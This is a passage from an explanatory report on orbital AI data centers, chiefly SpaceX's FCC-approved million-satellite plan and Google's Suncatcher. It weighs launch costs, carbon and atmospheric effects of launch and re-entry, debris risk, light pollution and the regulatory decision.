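| None (SpaceX's own satellites) | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 18 | 6 |
| 75% | Not possible | 18 |

With the current payload and a 75% margin, the $5 million would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing to pay for the rocket. SpaceX could launch its own satellites for $200 per kilogram after reusing the rocket far fewer times than it typically reuses a Falcon booster. Google might have to wait for a larger Starship, cheaper operations or a competitor.

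Forethought judges that Starship's rivals are three to five years behind, and knows of no comparable program in Europe, Japan or India. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage, according to Forethought. China's Long March 9, designed for 150 tons, is due to fly between 2030 and 2033. Google's researchers expect Blue Origin and others to eventually reduce SpaceX's margins, though this is more likely in the mid-2030s than in this decade.

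SpaceX would also have some reason to cut its price even without a rival. A company that can leave its computers on the ground will not pay $3,000 per kilogram to launch thousands of satellites, but it might pay $200. If launches cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram, selling 36,000 tons a year at $200 per kilogram would earn it about $5 billion a year after launch costs. This applies only once SpaceX has rockets to spare. While Starships are scarce, it will probably use most of them for its own Starlink and AI satellites, and outside customers may struggle to book launches at any price.

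## Would orbital data centers help or harm the environment?

In its March 2026 reply to objectors, SpaceX called orbital data centers "the most environmentally responsible choice" for meeting AI demand. Once in orbit, they would burn no fossil fuel, use no cooling water and take up almost no land. Google also cites these benefits in its case for Suncatcher.

These savings could be large. A data center that removed a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation would use about 36,000 tons of water a day, though many newer sites recirculate their water and need much less. Generating a gigawatt from natural gas releases around 4.4 million tons of carbon dioxide (CO₂) a year. Generating it from sunlight on the ground would take about 27 square kilometers of solar cells at middle latitudes. But making the chips takes the same water and energy wherever they are used, and orbital data centers add pollution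 from rockets and from satellites that burn up on re-entry.

The prototype causes very little harm. Even if it weighs half a ton, launching it and letting it burn up would account for about 26 tons of greenhouse gases, roughly what two Americans cause in a year. It also shared a rocket that would probably have flown without it. The serious questions concern fleets of thousands of satellites or more.

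### Two opposite answers on carbon

Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025), in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, conclude that computing in orbit causes significantly more carbon emissions than computing on the ground. They calculate that launching a kilogram on a Falcon 9 and later letting it burn up causes emissions with the same warming effect as 51.7 kg of CO₂. A Starship that flies 20 times would reduce this to 34.4 kg.

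Re-entry accounts for about a third of both figures. Its heat makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, about 0.4 kg for every kilogram that burns up. Reusing a rocket more often would help only a little, because Starship's fuel causes 18.9 kg per kilogram of cargo and the satellite's re-entry another 13.2 kg. The study leaves out the nitrogen oxides that a returning Starship would create.

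Over a five-year mission, a processor running at full load causes twice as many emissions in orbit as on the ground if a Falcon 9 launches it, and 1.6 times as many if Starship does.

Bargatin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for their tethered chain. Launching one of its 10 kg, 2 kW computing units releases about 630 kg of CO₂ with a Falcon 9 or 330 kg with a Starship. Running the same unit on the ground with electricity from natural gas would release about 8,000 kg every year. By these numbers, five years on the ground would release 60 to 120 times as much CO₂ as the launch, though the researchers describe the difference as an order of magnitude.

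The studies differ most in which electricity they assume orbital data centers would replace. Bargatin and colleagues assume gas power at 500 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, whereas Ohs and colleagues assume solar panels with batteries at 34 grams. Rocket fuel does not explain the disagreement. Bargatin and colleagues assume more fuel per kilogram of cargo because their chain would fly at 1,600 km.

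The tethered design is also extremely light, at 5 kg per kilowatt. At Turyshev's typical figure of 40 kg per kilowatt, a 2 kW satellite would weigh 80 kg, and launching it would release about 5,000 kg of CO₂ with a Falcon 9 or 2,600 kg with a Starship. That is 8 to 15 times less than the emissions from generating the same power with gas for five years, so "an order of magnitude" is about right for a realistic satellite.

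This estimate still covers only the fuel burned during launch. Bargatin and colleagues leave out fuel production, manufacture and re-entry. The table instead uses figures from Ohs and colleagues, which include re-entry and building the rocket, and spreads the emissions over five years of constant computing.

| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Falcon 9, grams per kWh | Starship, grams per kWh |
|---|---|---|
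| 5 kg (tethered chain) | 6 | 4 |
| 14.3 kg (SpaceX's AI1) | 17 | 11 |
| 40 kg (Turyshev) | 47 | 31 |

All of these are far below the 500 grams for gas. How they compare with the 34 grams for solar power and batteries on the ground depends on the satellite's weight. Making the solar panels adds at least 14 grams, based on the figure Ohs and colleagues use for ordinary panels. With that included, an AI1 launched on Starship would be somewhat cleaner than the ground system, and a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would be somewhat dirtier.

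The energy calculation by Ohs and colleagues also needs correcting because it treats every kilowatt-hour as if it passed through a battery, which a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would rarely use. The solar panels alone cause emissions of 6.3 to 7.5 grams per kilowatt-hour in orbit, about half the 14 grams on the ground. Orbit loses this advantage only when the calculation includes a battery, which raises the totals to 52 to 66 grams in orbit and 34 on the ground.

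The other assumption favors orbit. The model counts all 1,367 watts of sunlight per square meter as electricity, although real cells convert only 20% to 30%. With 22%-efficient cells and no battery, energy in orbit comes to about 34 grams with a Falcon 9 and 29 with a Starship. Emissions in orbit are therefore close to those of clean power on the ground. A company that would otherwise build a gas plant could cut its emissions a great deal by going to orbit, but one with access to nuclear, geothermal or solar power would gain little or nothing.

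The environmental case for computing in orbit is stronger when the data comes from satellites. Ohs and colleagues consider data that has to pass through one other satellite on its way to the ground. Processing this data in orbit emits less carbon than processing it on the ground if it shrinks the data to about half its original size or less, assuming the hardware is launched on a Falcon 9. With a Starship launch, shrinking it to 70% is enough.

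### What rockets leave in the upper atmosphere

Neither study counts soot. Soot from a truck usually stays in the air for days or weeks before rain washes it out. A rocket releases some of its soot in the stratosphere, above the rain, where it can remain for years. The dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, and this warming can change the winds and chemistry that control the ozone layer. A ton of soot from a rocket therefore does much more harm to the climate than a ton released near the ground.

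Each Falcon 9 flight burns about 156 tons of kerosene, which produces a lot of soot. Starship burns methane, which should be much cleaner, but it uses about 1,030 tons per flight. A gigawatt of satellites at 40 kg per kilowatt would weigh 40,000 tons and take 400 flights to launch at the current Starship's advertised capacity. Replacing them every five years would take 80 flights a year, burning about 82,000 tons of methane. Measurements of soot from large methane engines in flight would make the effect much easier to judge.

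Burning 1,030 tons of methane also produces roughly 2,300 tons of water vapor, a greenhouse gas, some of which ends up in the normally very dry upper atmosphere. Unburned methane traps much more heat than CO₂, so leaking 1% of the fuel during production and handling would add about a tenth to the warming from a flight's CO₂.

### What burning satellites leave behind

Satellites commonly contain aluminum. When one burns up, some of the metal combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide. In 2022, re-entering satellites raised the amount of aluminum in the atmosphere to 29.5% above its natural level, according to AGU's *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*.

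NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) describes a simulation of a much larger amount, 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year. Atmospheric scientist Chris Maloney and three colleagues, who ran the simulation, consider that level consistent with the expected growth of satellite networks by 2040. In the simulation, 20,000 to 40,000 tons built up in the lower stratosphere and just below it, mostly outside the tropics. Parts of the upper atmosphere near the poles warmed by about 1.5 °C, and the winds that circle Antarctica slowed by about 10%.

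The 10,000 tons is the mass of the oxide, but van Berkel reports it as the mass of the satellites. A satellite produces less than its own weight in oxide. In AGU's example, a 250 kg satellite that is 30% aluminum produces about 30 kg of oxide, or 12% of its mass. If all its aluminum burned, it would produce 142 kg, or 57%.

| Fleet, with five-year lives | Satellites re-entering per year | Oxide at 12% | Oxide at 57% |
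|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW at 10 kg per kilowatt (Musk) | 2,000 tons | 240 tons | 1,100 tons |
| 1 GW at 40 kg per kilowatt (Turyshev) | 8,000 tons | 960 tons | 4,500 tons |
| One million AI1s | 340,000 tons | 41,000 tons | 190,000 tons |

One gigawatt would therefore produce about 2% to 45% of the simulated amount. A million AI1s would produce 4 to 19 times the simulated amount, well outside the range that Maloney and his colleagues studied. Van Berkel is right that Musk's goals go far beyond the simulation, but comparing a million tons of satellites with 10,000 tons of oxide makes the gap look larger than it is.

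It is unclear whether the overall effect on the ozone layer would be helpful or harmful. In the simulation, the slower winds led to a weaker ozone hole in the Antarctic spring. But aluminum oxide can also speed up reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone. Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2025) state in *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols* that their model leaves out interactions between the particles and stratospheric chemistry, so its ozone result is incomplete and the true effect could be harmful.

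Scientists also disagree about how soon any harm would appear. The researchers cited by AGU estimate that the particles could take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer from the altitude where satellites burn up. In the simulation by Maloney (2025), the oxide builds up in the stratosphere within one to two years. The shorter time seems more plausible for much of the material, because air sinks over the poles in winter and carries small particles down far faster than they would fall on their own.

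Re-entering hardware releases more than aluminum. ChemistryViews describes a study of 43 elements it releases, including chlorine and bromine, which can both destroy ozone. An AI satellite would also carry far more chips, circuit boards and cooling equipment than most current satellites, so estimates based on older designs may not fit it well. *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that research on the environmental harm from re-entry is still scarce.

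Satellites that burn up completely are still safer for people on the ground. NASA requires the chance that a re-entering object kills or injures someone to be below 1 in 10,000. A million satellites with five-year lives would mean 200,000 re-entries a year. If each barely met that limit, they would cause about 20 casualties a year. To avoid that, SpaceX would have to either make almost everything burn up, which puts more material into the atmosphere, or steer the remains into empty ocean.

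SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science of re-entry. It says it will start with far fewer satellites than its license allows, measure their effects and adjust its plans before expanding. It also offers to time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them. Expanding gradually could work if the particles from re-entry reach the stratosphere within a year or two. If they take decades, SpaceX could finish the whole fleet before the effects of the first satellites became clear.

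### Debris and crowded orbits

To answer worries about crowding, SpaceX calculated that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude, counting a tube one kilometer wide around each orbit in its sample layout. But volume is a poor measure of collision risk because satellites move at more than 7 km per second and their paths cross.

The sample layout puts about 495,000 satellites between 686 and 744 km. If they were spread evenly and crossed one another at around 10 km per second, a dead satellite in that band would pass within a kilometer of a working one about every 40 minutes. The working satellites could dodge it if its path were known accurately.

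The satellites could not dodge fragments too small to track. If each satellite had 600 square meters of solar panels, as AI1 does, such a fragment would hit one of them after about nine months on average. Most hits would only punch a hole in a thin panel, but some would disable a satellite or create more fragments. Turyshev notes that impacts increase with exposed area. A million AI1s would have about 600 square kilometers of panels, nearly 600 times as much as Starlink has now.

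Astrophysicist Adam Becker warned of "a cascading set of space junk collisions" in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). In such a cascade, debris from each collision causes further collisions. His warning concerns SpaceX's million-satellite fleet, which he also called "a fantasy" that will never fly.

SpaceX's best argument is its record. In March, only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. It also shares its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour and moves them when the risk of collision is still much lower than most operators accept. However, most Starlink satellites fly low enough for the air to bring down a dead one within a few years. SpaceX's sample layout puts half the new fleet near 1,000 km, where debris can remain for centuries, so the same failure rate would leave many more dead satellites in orbit.

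The company plans to check each satellite at a low altitude before raising it, which should prevent many failures higher up. A Starlink satellite takes about 16 days to climb past the International Space Station to its working orbit. At that pace, replacing 200,000 satellites a year would mean nearly 9,000 were climbing at any time, almost as many as in the whole Starlink network.

Amazon objected that a "wall of satellites" would make it hard for other companies to launch. SpaceX replied that its orbits would leave regular gaps and that it has already moved satellites out of the way for Amazon's rockets. Amazon has a commercial interest in delaying SpaceX, but NASA also asked for more detail on the planned orbits to work out when its own launches could pass through.

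### A brighter sky

If a million satellites were in orbit, about 58,000 would be above the horizon at any moment, averaged over the globe. On a dark night, a person can see only a few thousand stars. Many of the satellites would be in Earth's shadow or too faint to see, but those in dawn-dusk orbits would pass overhead at twilight, lit by the Sun.

SpaceX aims to keep each satellite fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint for most people to see in a very dark sky. Fainter objects have higher magnitudes, and each step is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness. AI1's panels have almost six times the area of a Starlink v2 mini's. At the same distance and with the same reflectivity, AI1 would be nearly two magnitudes brighter, so SpaceX has to reduce its brightness considerably more than it does with Starlink. It could, for example, shade parts of the satellite and turn the panels and radiators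 to reflect less light toward the ground.

SpaceX's target of magnitude 7 is sensible because it matches the limit recommended by the International Astronomical Union and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. But a satellite that meets it would still leave a streak in long-exposure images, and a million of them would leave far more streaks than today's satellites do.

Infrared light is harder to reduce because a satellite has to radiate its heat. Van Berkel calls the 100 kW that each satellite would emit "a major headache for infrared astronomy". SpaceX notes that no widely accepted limits exist and says it will help the National Science Foundation develop some. Keeping the radiators edge-on to the Earth would reduce the infrared sent straight down.

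Satellites can also interfere with radio telescopes. Van Berkel describes how LOFAR, a European radio telescope, detected unintended emissions from three Starlinks between 115 and 175 megahertz. SpaceX responds to concerns about radio interference by citing its plan to use radio only as a backup. That reduces interference from deliberate transmissions, but a satellite's electronics can leak radio waves even when its transmitter is off. A rack of AI chips and its power supply could leak more than a Starlink does, and the total leakage would grow with the number of satellites.

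### What regulators have required

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Several groups asked the FCC to do this for SpaceX's application. They included DarkSky, which campaigns against light pollution, and the American Astronomical Society.

SpaceX argued that the law doesn't apply to satellites because it excludes decisions with effects "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The company added that the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies already review launches.

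The argument is weak for re-entry and light pollution. In Maloney's simulation, aluminum oxide accumulates between 30 degrees latitude and the poles, a region that includes most of the continental United States. Americans would also see the satellites from their backyards. Launch reviews don't fully solve the problem, because much of the harm comes years later, when the satellites burn up.

The FCC nevertheless sided with the industry. On September 30, 2026, it voted to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to Jewett's *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (2026) and SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). Eight weeks later, it approved the million satellites without an environmental review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers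 Denounce FCC Approval* (2026).

The FCC found that SpaceX's plan meets its orbital debris rules and that the satellites serve the public interest. It treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its authority, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX's promises about brightness and phased deployment therefore appear voluntary.

The FCC had been more careful in January, when it approved another 7,500 second-generation Starlinks, for a total of 15,000, but put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that the agency considered the design largely unproven in orbit and had safety concerns about higher altitudes. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to AI1, which has never flown and could operate at up to 2,000 km.

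Viasat and Amazon also asked the FCC to reject the application, but unlike the astronomers, both compete with SpaceX. Brogan (2026) reports in *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* that after the approval, the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", and other astronomical organizations also reacted with alarm.

Google has not proposed a fleet of a particular size, so it has had less to justify. Beals told NPR that his team thinks a lot about the open questions surrounding orbital data centers. If Google builds a large network, it will need an FCC license too. Its chances of getting one without an environmental review may depend on whether SpaceX's approval stands. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks* that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn that approval.
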